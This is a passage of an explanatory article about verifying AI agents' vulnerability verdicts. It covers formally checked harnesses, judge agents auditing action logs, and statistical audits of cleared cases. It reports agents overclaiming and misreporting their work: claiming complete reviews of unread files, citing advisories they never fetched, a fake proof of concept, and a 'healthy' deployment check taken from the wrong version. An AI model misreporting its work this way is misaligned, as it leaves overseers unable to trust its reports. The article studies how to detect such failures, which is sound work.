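If the harness fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a limit. Once a harness passes, Eva analyses it for up to five minutes in a quick run or 15 minutes in a more precise one.

Each warning has three possible outcomes. The outcome is "no bug" if Eva shows that the error can't occur in the harness, "still alarmed" if Eva analyses the harness but can't rule the error out, and "unresolved" if no harness passes the checks or the analysis produces no usable result. Only "no bug" removes the warning. In EVIDENT, unlike in *QASecClaw*, no answer from the model can close a warning.

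If Eva never reaches a line, either the line can't run or the harness is broken. EVIDENT accepts the first explanation only if Eva reached an earlier point on the path and raised no alarm before the line. One warning concerned a branch that runs only if the kernel was built with a certain audio option. The option was off, but a model reading the source treated the branch as one that could run. EVIDENT compiles the harness with the settings of the kernel being analysed, so Eva could detect that the branch never runs. That verdict applies only to builds with the option off.

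Compiling against the real source also helps when a model confuses the version in question with a later one. Later Linux kernels check some sound settings before passing them to the driver, and some models dismissed warnings about an older kernel because they assumed it did the same. A harness can't call a check that doesn't exist in the older source, and EVIDENT is designed to reject a harness that restricts the input to imitate the check.

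### Results on 200 warnings

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings: 40 real bugs and 160 false alarms. In the paper's October 2026 revision, EVIDENT removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms, depending on the language model, and none of the bugs. An analyst would still have 98 to 122 warnings to review, but 33% to 41% of them would be real, up from 20%.

The researchers also tested filters that let the model decide. With GPT-5.5, these were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than EVIDENT but missed 27.5% to 45.0% of the bugs, or 11 to 18 of the 40. Accuracy is again a poor measure, since dismissing all 200 warnings would be 80% accurate.

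On these figures, EVIDENT is the better choice if a miss is at least twice as bad as a false alarm. At best, a filter would give 11 more correct verdicts than EVIDENT and miss only 11 bugs, so it would remove at most 22 more false alarms.

The June version compares the filters in more detail on the 126 warnings from Suture, which included 39 of the bugs. One competing filter was BugLens, the system Li and Pei describe, which leads a model through a series of questions about the code. Another was OpenAI's Codex agent, which could search the whole kernel source.

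| System | False alarms removed (of 87) | Bugs removed (of 39) | Removals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT, GPT-5.5 | 55 | 0 | 0% |
| BugLens, GPT-5.5 | 58 | 14 | 19% |
| BugLens, o3-mini | 64 | 17 | 21% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 55 | 18 | 25% |

Codex removed the same number of false alarms as EVIDENT, but it also dismissed 18 real bugs. It cost about $1.20 per warning, while each EVIDENT attempt cost $0.50. Both GPT-5.5 filters caught the sound-driver bug that the earlier filter had missed, but they made mistakes on other warnings. EVIDENT was the most accurate in this comparison, but not in the October one.

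BugLens looks much worse here than in Li and Pei's evaluation, where it missed no bugs with o3-mini. The two teams, which share several members, defined bugs differently. Li and Pei counted errors that affect security. The EVIDENT team counted any error that the code can reach, whether or not an attacker could exploit it, and removed BugLens's step for judging security impact. The filters' miss rates are therefore shares of reachable errors, and the rates for exploitable errors could be higher or lower.

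Weaker models made EVIDENT less useful but not less safe in this test. With GPT-5.4 mini, it removed 40 of the 87 false alarms and left 41 of the 126 warnings unresolved, including 12 real bugs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it removed 47 false alarms and left 18 warnings unresolved. It dismissed no real bugs with either model. A weak model often fails to write a usable harness, and each failure leaves a warning for a person to review.

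A weak model can also do better when an analyser finishes the reasoning. One false alarm involved a driver that limited a count to 18 before filling two 18-element arrays. In BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini identified the right check, comparing the limit with the array size, but never looked up the two numbers, so it kept the warning. In EVIDENT, the same model wrote a harness, the compiler supplied both numbers, and Eva found no possible error.

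### Relaxing the restrictions

The June version also tests three variants of EVIDENT on the 126 Suture warnings. The first skips the checks on the harness. The second skips them too and lets the model choose the input range. The third sets up the harness by fixed rules and leaves the model little to decide.

| Variant | Correct verdicts | Bugs removed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94 | 0 | 7 |
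| No checks | 97 | 6 | 5 |
| No checks, model chooses ranges | 94 | 7 | 14 |
| Fixed rules | 29 | 0 | 80 |

Without the checks, about one in 12 of the "no bug" verdicts was wrong, even though a formal analyser, Eva, made every decision. Eva had analysed harnesses that never exercised the behaviour in the warning. The variant without the checks was also the most accurate of the four.

The fixed rules were safe but resolved little, because they often failed to recreate enough of the kernel for Eva to reach the suspicious code. The language model is therefore useful in the full system.

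In October, the researchers tried giving the final decision back to the model after showing it Eva's results. The model's decisions mostly matched Eva's. It removed no more false alarms than Eva did, and when its decisions differed, it sometimes removed real bugs that Eva had flagged.

### What the proof leaves out

Eva's proof is about the harness, so it applies to the driver that the warning is about only if every error of the reported kind that can occur in the driver can also occur in the harness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't prove this. The checks can rule out an unsuitable harness, but a harness that passes may still leave out an execution that matters.

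Bühler and colleagues give an example of how easily this happens. One function sets a variable called `ok1` to 1, and a second function does its work only if `ok1` isn't 0. If somebody analyses the second function alone as if it were a complete program, Eva treats `ok1` as still having its initial value of 0, so it skips the work and misses any error there. EVIDENT's check for other fixed values is meant to catch this, but a harness can go wrong in many ways. According to the October version, the checks target mistakes that the researchers had already seen.

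Experience with harnesses for bounded model checking also suggests caution. Like Eva, this method looks for errors in all executions of a harness, but often only up to a set number of loop iterations. Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, wrote 73 harnesses by hand for parts of four embedded operating systems and put 89 known memory errors back into the code. The harnesses exposed 66 of the errors, and another eight when the researchers raised the limits. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined 2,005 harnesses from 24 projects, most of them apparently written by people. Of these harnesses, 63% restricted the inputs and 31.2% replaced some functions with simpler models. Many of these restrictions are probably justified, but an overly narrow one can hide a real error.

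EVIDENT uses simplified models too. The researchers wrote them to replace kernel functions that Eva can't easily analyse, such as those that allocate memory. If a real function can return something that its model can't, Eva's proof may not hold for the driver.

EVIDENT doesn't model code running concurrently, either. One part of a driver might check a length, and another might change it before the first part uses it. Eva could prove that the first part is safe on its own, but the error would still be possible. Bühler and colleagues warn of a similar problem with interrupts, which can run a function at any point in the main program.

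The analyser may also contain mistakes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recounts how researchers tested Frama-C with Csmith, a program that generates C code to test compilers. As a result, 50 bugs in Frama-C were found and fixed. Some bugs in an analyser, though not all, can make it miss errors.

The test has limits beyond the small number of bugs. The researchers debugged the checks on the same 200 warnings used for the results, although with a different model. All but one of the 40 bugs came from Suture's warnings, so the test provides almost no evidence about misses among the 74 CodeQL warnings. The labels also depend partly on human review, and Li and Pei found that earlier reviewers had dismissed four real bugs among Suture's warnings. If any of the 160 warnings labelled as false alarms is also a real bug, EVIDENT may have removed it without this being counted as a miss.

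### From one warning to a whole product

A "no bug" verdict covers much less than a claim that a system is not affected. The verdict concerns one type of error at one line, and the warning specifies both. For a CVE, somebody would often have to identify the error type and line first. The same flaw may also cause errors at several lines, and a harness that starts from one function may not cover other routes to the same code.

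Li and colleagues tested only Android kernel drivers, and only certain memory and integer errors, such as writing outside an array or exceeding the largest number a variable can hold. Log4Shell is in Java code, which Eva doesn't analyse.

EVIDENT also doesn't determine whether an attacker can exploit an error, so a "still alarmed" verdict doesn't mean that a product is affected. In the June version, 28 of the 68 warnings with that verdict were false alarms. In 16 of them, Eva lacked information about how distant parts of the code relate, such as a pointer and the length of the data it points to. In the other 12, the harness or the kernel models left too much of the state unconstrained, so Eva analysed situations that can't arise in a real driver.

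## Can a second agent audit the verdict?

Eva can settle only some kinds of error in C programs, so most not-affected claims still rest on an agent's account of what it examined. If the software that runs the agent logs the agent's actions, a second agent can compare the account with the log. Barsch and colleagues built SCARVA, published in November 2026, to do this for vulnerability assessments.

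### Reports that don't match the record

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, so these rates may not apply to easier work.

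Ordinary programming work has the same problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions in public repositories and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. They then gave GPT-6 Astra access to the record and had it look for such claims. Given a one-line request, it found 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of its flags were correct. When it followed a procedure based on a catalogue of common mistakes, those figures rose to 86.98% and 90.93%.

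A model can therefore do this kind of audit fairly well, but it misses a lot when asked casually. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that helps human auditors by linking each claim to the recorded actions and checks behind it.

### How SCARVA works

The first agent in SCARVA receives a CVE identifier and the source code of an application and a library. It can search the web, run commands and build the programs. Separate software records its commands, file reads and web requests. The agent finishes with a verdict and a list of claims that support it. The verdict can be "affected", "not affected" or, if the evidence is insufficient, "potentially affected".

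A judge agent then receives the report and the record. It can search the web but can't open any source code beyond what the record includes. Barsch and colleagues withhold the rest of the code so that the judge checks the evidence instead of repeating the assessment. The judge isn't told which model wrote the report, and when there are several judges, they work independently.

The table shows how this applies to the earlier invented example, in which an agent searched the `src` folder for calls to `unpack` and missed one in the plugins.

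| Claim in the report | What the record contains | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "According to the advisory, the flaw is in `unpack`" | No request for the advisory | Unsupported |
| "I found no call to `unpack` in `src`" | A search of `src` with no results | Supported |
| "The application never calls `unpack`" | The same search | Goes beyond the evidence |

A judge can reject the third claim without knowing about the plugins, but it can't find the missing call without the code.

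The judge also scores the assessment from 0 to 2 on each of ten dimensions, for a maximum of 20.

| Dimension | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the agent examined the right package, dependency path and source files |
| Dependency | Whether it used the versions specified for the case |
| Vulnerability | Whether it established that the library has the flaw or the fix, and why |
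| Integration | Whether it traced how an attacker's input gets from the application to the vulnerable function |
| Reachability | Whether it established the build, settings and other conditions under which the code runs |
| Evidence | The quality and relevance of the supporting material |
| Tool use | Whether recorded actions back up the inspections and tests it claims |
| Classification | Whether the evidence supports the verdict |
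| Proof of concept | Whether it described any demonstration of the flaw, and its result, accurately |
| Artifacts | Whether it produced the required files |

The judge adds its own verdict and a list of recommendations. The first agent then starts again in a new session with the judges' reports and produces a second assessment.

### Three groups of cases

Barsch and colleagues assembled 54 cases in three groups of 18. In the first group, the library has a known vulnerability that an attacker can exploit through the application, as with Heartbleed in nginx. In the second, the library has a known vulnerability that an attacker can't exploit that way, as with Brotli in MongoDB. In the third, the library has no known vulnerability, which tests whether an agent invents one. The right answer for both the second and third groups is "not affected".

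Some of the 54 cases share a vulnerability, so the first two groups cover only 26 different ones. For example, the same overflow in the image library libwebp appears with Chrome, Electron, Firefox and Wireshark. Barsch and colleagues describe all the cases as C or C++, but one concerns Traefik, which is written in Go. Some of the flaws, including Heartbleed, are old enough that a model may have learned the answer in training.

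The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of affected cases the agent gets right and the share of unaffected cases it gets right. A program that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

### Clearances that mean very little

Eight models assessed the cases three times each without a judge. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Right: exploitable flaw | Right: flaw not exploitable | Right: no known flaw | "Not affected" verdicts that were wrong |
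|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | 66.7% | 57.4% | 96.3% | 55.6% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.7% | 74.1% | 81.5% | 9.3% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.3% | 61.1% | 88.9% | 25.9% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.2% | 62.3% | 78.2% | 33.7% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 | 58.3% | 35.2% | 87.0% | 75.9% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.9% | 70.4% | 75.9% | 14.8% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.6% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 12.6% | 29% |
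| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.6% | 53.7% | 88.9% | 25.9% | 29% |

These results count "potentially affected" as "affected", because a cautious analyst would act on either. An agent therefore gets an exploitable case wrong only by calling the system not affected. GPT-5.6 Luna made this error in about a quarter of exploitable cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in nearly half and Gemma 4 in almost two-thirds.

One-third of all the cases are affected. After a "not affected" verdict from one of these models, the chance that the case is affected is still 22% to 29%.

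In Shi and colleagues' test, the older Claude Opus 4.6 missed only about one in eight affected projects. That test used Python, Java and Go projects, and C and C++ may be harder to analyse. SCARVA's agents also sometimes assessed the wrong version of a library, which explains many of their wrong clearances.

### Hedges counted as false alarms

Six of the eight models were right on fewer than 34% of the cases with no known vulnerability. Many of their errors were hedged answers rather than invented vulnerabilities.

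Barsch and colleagues also publish scores with "potentially affected" counted as "not affected". This raises Claude Opus 5.5's score from 55.6% to 71.8%. Since unaffected cases make up half of the score, the 16.2-point rise means that the model hedged by answering "potentially affected" on at least 32.4% of them. Under the first scoring, it got 42.6% of them wrong, so at least three-quarters of its apparent false alarms were hedges. For Gemma 4, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 30%.

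Since these hedges aren't wrong clearances, the low scores for this group are mostly a warning about workload.

The results for libraries without a known flaw are also hard to reconcile with the remark in the paper's conclusion that the assessing agent "tends to answer *not affected*". An agent with that tendency would do well on these libraries, but most of the models avoided a firm "not affected". The remark fits the first two groups better. Half of those cases are affected, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Sol cleared more than half of them.

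Barsch and colleagues also ran two of the models on the same cases using Shi and colleagues' simpler method, which requires the agent to choose between "affected" and "not affected". With this method, Qwen 3.8 was right on 98.1% of the cases with no known flaw, but on only 40.7% of the exploitable ones. The simpler method differs in other ways too, such as not giving the agent the library's source code, but the pattern is what one would expect if Qwen answered "not affected" in cases where it would otherwise have hedged.

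### Mistakes in 96 assessments

Barsch and colleagues reviewed 12 assessments from each model by hand, 96 in total. In 37 of them, the agent treated missing evidence as evidence, for instance as a sign that the vulnerable behaviour was absent. Min and colleagues found the same mistake in models that answered questions from incomplete lists.

Agents also cited sources that they may never have read. In eleven claims, agents said they had obtained outside material. The judges found four of these claims supported, four partly supported and one unsupported. The record contradicted the other two because it showed no retrieval of the cited advisory. The agent may have remembered the advisory from training or made up its contents, so the reader can't treat the citation as a source that somebody checked.

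Some "affected" verdicts had weak support too. The agents described 14 of their chains from an attacker's input to the flaw as complete, but 11 contained at least one link that the agent had marked "likely" rather than "proven". All 18 assessments with an "affected" verdict included a proof of concept, but only one ran against the application and reproduced the flaw. Another only printed the result it was supposed to demonstrate. Three of the four judges caught that, but the fourth, Muse Glimmer, accepted it.

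### The right answer about the wrong version

The most serious mistake was checking the wrong version of the software. In nine of the 32 reviewed assessments of exploitable cases, the agent examined a newer, fixed version and concluded that the application was not affected. Gemma 4, for example, examined OpenSSL 4.0 in a case that concerned OpenSSL 1.1.1m.

Using the wrong version may explain most of the wrong clearances. Without a judge, the models wrongly cleared about 40% of exploitable cases on average. If the 32 reviewed assessments were typical, about 13 of them were wrong clearances, and nine of those came from this mistake.

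Judges wrote 28 reports on these nine assessments. All 28 accepted the classification as correct, though at least two warned that it might not hold for older versions.

I think this is the most important result in the paper. The judges checked whether the agent's actions supported its claims, and here they did. The agent had opened the code for OpenSSL 4.0 and found the fix there, so its conclusion was sound for that version, but the question was about a different version.

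The "dependency" dimension is meant to catch this mistake, but the judges' scores on it had almost no correlation with whether the assessment was right (an average of −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1). Barsch and colleagues describe the right version as the one in the prompt, but they also withheld the details of each case from both agents, so it is unclear how plainly the judges knew which version to expect. They blame the set-up for the agents' mistake, because neither the prompt nor the supplied code enforced the version, and they expect stricter limits to help. Anyone with the product's SBOM can compare the version numbers without an agent.

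Yang and colleagues found the same kind of error in ordinary programming work. In one session, an agent fixed a bug and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check result was real but came from the previous version, which was still running. Of the 339 inaccurate claims they classified, 12 credited real work or results to the wrong version.

### Twenty-eight reports are not 28 opinions

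Unanimous agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, made from five models with two prompts each, choose the better of two answers. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

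independent judges. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

More accurate models weren't more independent. Three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. These figures come from comparisons of chatbot answers, so the correlation could be different for vulnerability reports. SCARVA's judges also had another reason to agree, because all the judges of an assessment worked from the same record.

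*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports unanimous mistakes by agent reviewers during a search for new flaws. The reviewers all dismissed one flaw that later received a CVE identifier, and ten endorsed another supposed flaw that a single test then disproved.

### What a second attempt gains

Barsch and colleagues tested 18 combinations of an assessing model and one or more judges. Balanced accuracy rose in 13 and fell in the other five, by up to 3.0 percentage points. Seven of the 13 gains were smaller than five points. The best result came from Qwen 3.8 with a panel of four judges: Qwen 3.8 itself, Gemma 4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Glimmer.

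The table shows six of the combinations, with figures for the same model before and after judging. The fourth column counts "potentially affected" as "not affected".

| Assessing model | Judge | Balanced accuracy | Same, with hedges as "not affected" | Exploitable cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | Panel of four | 66.7% → 81.9% | 71.3% → 85.2% | 42.6% → 20.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.7% → 78.2% | 71.3% → 80.1% | 42.6% → 20.4% |
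| Gemma 4 | Panel of four | 58.3% → 65.3% | 61.1% → 67.1% | 64.8% → 61.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Itself | 59.3% → 75.4% | 72.2% → 71.8% | 38.9% → 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Itself | 55.6% → 63.0% | 71.8% → 69.6% | 46.3% → 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.6% → 61.2% | 71.8% → 73.8% | 46.3% → 27.1% |

Qwen improved a lot with the panel under either scoring method. But a single inexpensive judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, reduced Qwen's wrong clearances just as much. The panel's extra gain over Luna alone came entirely from the cases with no known vulnerability.

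Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 16.1 points by judging itself, the largest gain, but the gain disappears when hedges count as "not affected". Its score on libraries with no known flaw rose from 25.9% to 84.9%, so the feedback seems mainly to have led it to replace hedges with firm clearances. Those clearances were correct and would save an analyst work. Claude Opus 5.5 also cleared more of those libraries after judging itself, but it wrongly cleared slightly more of the exploitable cases.

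The best of the 18 combinations by this measure was Claude Haiku 5.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna as judge, and its agent still cleared 18.5% of the exploitable cases.

The panel halved the share of Qwen's "not affected" verdicts that were wrong, from 22% to 11%. If only 8% of cases were affected, as in Zhou and colleagues' sample of alerts, and Qwen handled known flaws equally well, the panel would reduce that share from 3.7% to 1.7%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but 1.7% is still above the 1% limit from the cost rule.

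It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the judges' criticism, because every judged agent also got a second attempt. Barsch and colleagues don't compare these attempts with second attempts made without a judge's report. They suggest that part of the benefit comes from prompting the agent to look again. Luna's results support this, because its scores barely distinguished right assessments from wrong ones, yet its feedback helped Qwen a great deal.

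The differences may also be partly due to chance. Qwen's score with the panel had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs, and the researchers didn't test whether the differences between combinations were statistically significant. The leading models mostly judged only their own assessments, so the results don't show which of them is the best judge. OpenAI's safety filters also interrupted some GPT-5.6 runs, while the researchers' Anthropic account had clearance for security work.

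The process isn't quick either. Qwen's median assessment took 36 minutes, not counting any judging, which is slightly longer than Shi and colleagues' human labellers needed per case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about two minutes.

### Using the judges' reports

A human analyst may care more about whether the judge's report shows which verdicts to doubt than about the second attempt. Barsch and colleagues reviewed 2,757 of the judges' 12,442 claim checks and found that 85.0% of those reviewed were correct. The share ranged from 79.4% for Gemma 4 to 93.9% for Claude Opus 5.5.

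These checks were compared with the recorded evidence, so the 85.0% measures how well the judges read the record. A judge is correct to confirm that an agent found the fix in OpenSSL 4.0, even though the agent's verdict is wrong for the version in question.

The total scores were less reliable. Their AUROC ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.6 Terra, close to chance, to 0.80 for Claude Opus 5.5. Only the scores from Opus and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.78) separated right from wrong assessments well. Barsch and colleagues recommend using the scores only to choose which assessments to audit first, and only when they come from the strongest judges.

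The scores for reachability, classification and vulnerability provided most of the useful information about whether the verdict was right. The scores for scope, integration, proof of concept and required files had little connection with its correctness. An analyst who reads only part of a judge's report should therefore start with its comments on how the code is reached and whether the evidence supports the verdict.

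Even an AUROC of 0.80 doesn't show how well the scores identify wrong clearances, because it covers all the assessments, including those of libraries with no known flaw. If the researchers counted hedges as "affected" here too, part of a judge's AUROC could come from giving low scores to hedged answers about harmless libraries. An analyst can already recognize those answers from the verdict. The judges unanimously accepted the nine wrong-version verdicts, which suggests that they may miss some of the most dangerous errors.

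### A verifier that asks questions

A SCARVA judge can't question the agent while assessing a report. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests a method in which one model, the verifier, cross-examines another, the prover. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and defends its answer with three to five smaller claims that can each be checked separately. The verifier can accept the argument, reject it or challenge the claim that seems weakest. If challenged, the prover defends that claim or changes its answer, and the exchange continues for up to 12 turns. The method treats an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

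On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, 84% to 98% of the answers the method accepted unchanged were right, depending on the models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, it accepted 77% of the answers unchanged. Of these, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest.

Asking Sonnet each question eight times and keeping only unanimous answers is simpler than cross-examination and did better on one measure. It kept answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Cross-examination needed about three model calls per question instead of eight, and the two methods caught partly different mistakes.

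The verifier also needs enough knowledge of the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right less often than the others (15.2% compared with about 22%). Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the answers accepted unchanged were again right more often than the rest (59.0% compared with 31.0%).

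These experiments didn't involve code, and the verifier had only the prover's arguments, with no record of its actions to check them against. Sedoc and colleagues also assume that the prover honestly defends its best answer. Even an honest prover could convince a verifier to accept a verdict based on the wrong version, because each claim about OpenSSL 4.0 might be true and easy to defend.

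## What can checking a sample of cleared cases show?

A judge agent can approve a wrong clearance, but a person can still pick some cleared cases at random and investigate each one from scratch. The results can be used to estimate an upper limit on how common mistakes are among the cases nobody rechecked, though not to identify which of those cases are wrong. Doctors, lawyers and software engineers developed ways to estimate how much a search has missed long before AI agents existed.

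### No mistakes in 300 checks

Suppose a share p of an agent's clearances is wrong and an analyst rechecks n of them, chosen at random. The chance of finding no mistakes is (1 − p)^n. If the analyst finds none, any p that makes this chance less than 5% is implausible. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. It works well when n is above 30.

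After 300 checks that find no mistakes, the analyst can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the clearances are wrong. Those checks take 150 hours at half an hour each, the time Shi and colleagues' labellers needed. A single mistake among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the analyst would need 473 checks in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back to 1%. Good agents will often fail such a test, because even if only 0.5% of an agent's clearances are wrong, 300 checks will find at least one mistake 78% of the time.

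The same arithmetic applies to EVIDENT, which dismissed none of 40 real bugs. If we treat the 40 as a random sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. This is a bound on EVIDENT's miss rate, whereas the 300 checks give a bound on the false omission rate.

The cost rule requires the expected chance that a system is affected, which is lower than the limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit in later decisions to be conservative can backfire. If the analyst considered every error rate equally likely before checking, the expected rate after n clean checks is 1/(n + 2). That rate falls below 1% after 99 checks, about 50 hours of work, and is 0.33% after 300. But the starting assumption is arbitrary, and other "neutral" assumptions give different answers.

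### Sampling the discard pile

In US lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software usually does much of the sorting, and nobody reads most of the documents it rejects. Lawyers use the term "elusion" for the share of rejected documents that are relevant, which is the false omission rate. An elusion test estimates this share from a random sample of the rejected documents.

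In e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), the information scientist Herbert Roitblat describes a version that works like the rule of three. Lawyers choose the highest elusion they would accept, calculate the sample size from it, and pass the search only if the sample contains no relevant documents. Roitblat published the formula in *Search and Information Retrieval Science* (2007).

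If the sample does contain relevant documents, lawyers can estimate how many the search missed:

missed ≈ (relevant documents in sample / sample size) × size of discard pile

recall ≈ relevant documents found / (found + missed)

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by an executive at a provider of document-review services, works through an invented case. Human reviewers read a million documents and marked 250,000 as relevant. The software discarded another 4 million unread. A sample of 2,000 discarded documents contained 40 relevant ones, or 2%, which suggests that 80,000 were missed. The estimated recall is 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Sampling error alone could put recall anywhere between about 70% and 81%.

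The estimate assumes that the human reviewers made no mistakes. In the example, samples of the documents they read show that 10% of those they marked relevant were irrelevant, and 40% of those they marked irrelevant were relevant. Correcting for these errors lowers recall to 37%. The law firm Redgrave described a similar real case in June 2026. The elusion test found no relevant documents in the discard pile, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then read a random sample from the whole collection, without knowing how anyone had classified the documents, and found that recall was 64%. Most of the missing documents had never reached the discard pile the software sampled, because human reviewers had rejected them.

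An audit of cleared cases depends on its reviewers in the same way. If a reviewer recognizes only a share v of the wrong clearances, a clean sample of n puts the limit at 3/(nv) instead of 3/n. A reviewer who recognizes half of them would need 600 clean checks to bring the limit down to 1%. For mistakes that the reviewer and the agent both make, v is zero and no sample is large enough. SCARVA's judges accepted all nine assessments that examined the wrong version, so an audit by those judges would have missed all nine errors. ACEDS also warns of bias when reviewers know that every document they are checking has already been rejected.

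Estimating how many affected systems an agent missed requires checking cases it cleared. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labelling only the items a search selected, however many, cannot put a useful limit on what it missed. Even a tight limit on the false omission rate, the share of cleared systems that are actually affected, wouldn't guarantee good recall, because a tool that clears every system can have a low rate when few are affected.

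### Planting errors

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a different method in 1972, which *Software Quality* describes. One member of a test team deliberately puts a known number of faults into a program, and the others look for faults without knowing which are planted. If they find the same share of planted and original faults, then

original faults ≈ original faults found × (faults planted / planted faults found).

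Suppose the team plants 100 faults, and the testers find 20 of them along with 60 original ones. They have found a fifth of the planted faults, so the 60 are probably a fifth of the originals. That makes 300 originals, 240 of them still in the program.

This estimate is accurate only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If the testers find planted faults twice as easily, they have found only a tenth of the real ones, and the true number is 600. One way to make planted faults realistic is to put back faults that people have already found and fixed, as Amusuo and colleagues did when they tested harnesses. But the faults nobody has found yet may be harder to find than these.

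The number of faults planted in each file can also affect the result. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files containing different numbers of vulnerabilities. In C files, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the vulnerabilities when each file had one, but only 62% when each had three. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% with one per file and 39% with nine. Newer models may do better, but for models like these, a test with one planted fault per file would overestimate recall on files with several real ones.

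Smyth and colleagues planted defects to measure what agents' reviews overlooked, though not to estimate how many real defects remained. They report that in one run, an agent reviewing 221 modules of billing software flagged two of four planted defects and never opened 85 of the modules. This result suggests a detection rate of 50%, but with only four defects, it is compatible with anything from about 7% to 93%.

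### Comparing two searches

Capture–recapture comes from ecology. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count how many have marks. In a software inspection, two reviewers take the place of the two catches. If they find n₁ and n₂ defects, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects, so presumably finds about half of all defects, which makes 30 in total. Together they have found 25, so about five are still unfound. Chapman's version of this estimate, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, corrects for small numbers and gives a total of 29.5.

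*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of this method in software inspections to Eick and colleagues in 1992. Eick's team applied it to 13 review sessions, but nobody knew the true number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions of the method. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, Briand's team could check the estimates because the four documents they used each had between 15 and 29 known defects.

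The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. If the program in the example also contained 20 defects that neither reviewer could recognize, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 30, though the true total would be 50.

False alarms push the estimate up instead. Takamatsu and colleagues showed this on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where the compiled files recorded every real use of one statement by another. They used that record as one list and the results of a text search as the other. Only 81.8% of the search's matches were right, and the estimated number of uses was 1.22 times the true number.

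Two runs of the same agent are unlikely to be independent. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared repeated reviews by language models with the findings of Snyk's own code scanner. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort found all of the scanner's SQL injection flaws but none of its cross-site request forgery flaws, which let a malicious page make a visitor's browser send unwanted requests. Comparing any two of these runs would suggest that no request forgery flaws remained. Some of the scanner's findings may be wrong, but the formula can't detect when every run misses the same kind of flaw.

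Using different tools doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examined why four systems missed vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Two causes, an incomplete understanding of library functions and an incomplete search of the code, explained 40 of Codex's 44 misses and 40 of Claude Code's 45. Shared causes make the systems more likely to miss the same vulnerabilities, though they didn't necessarily do so here.

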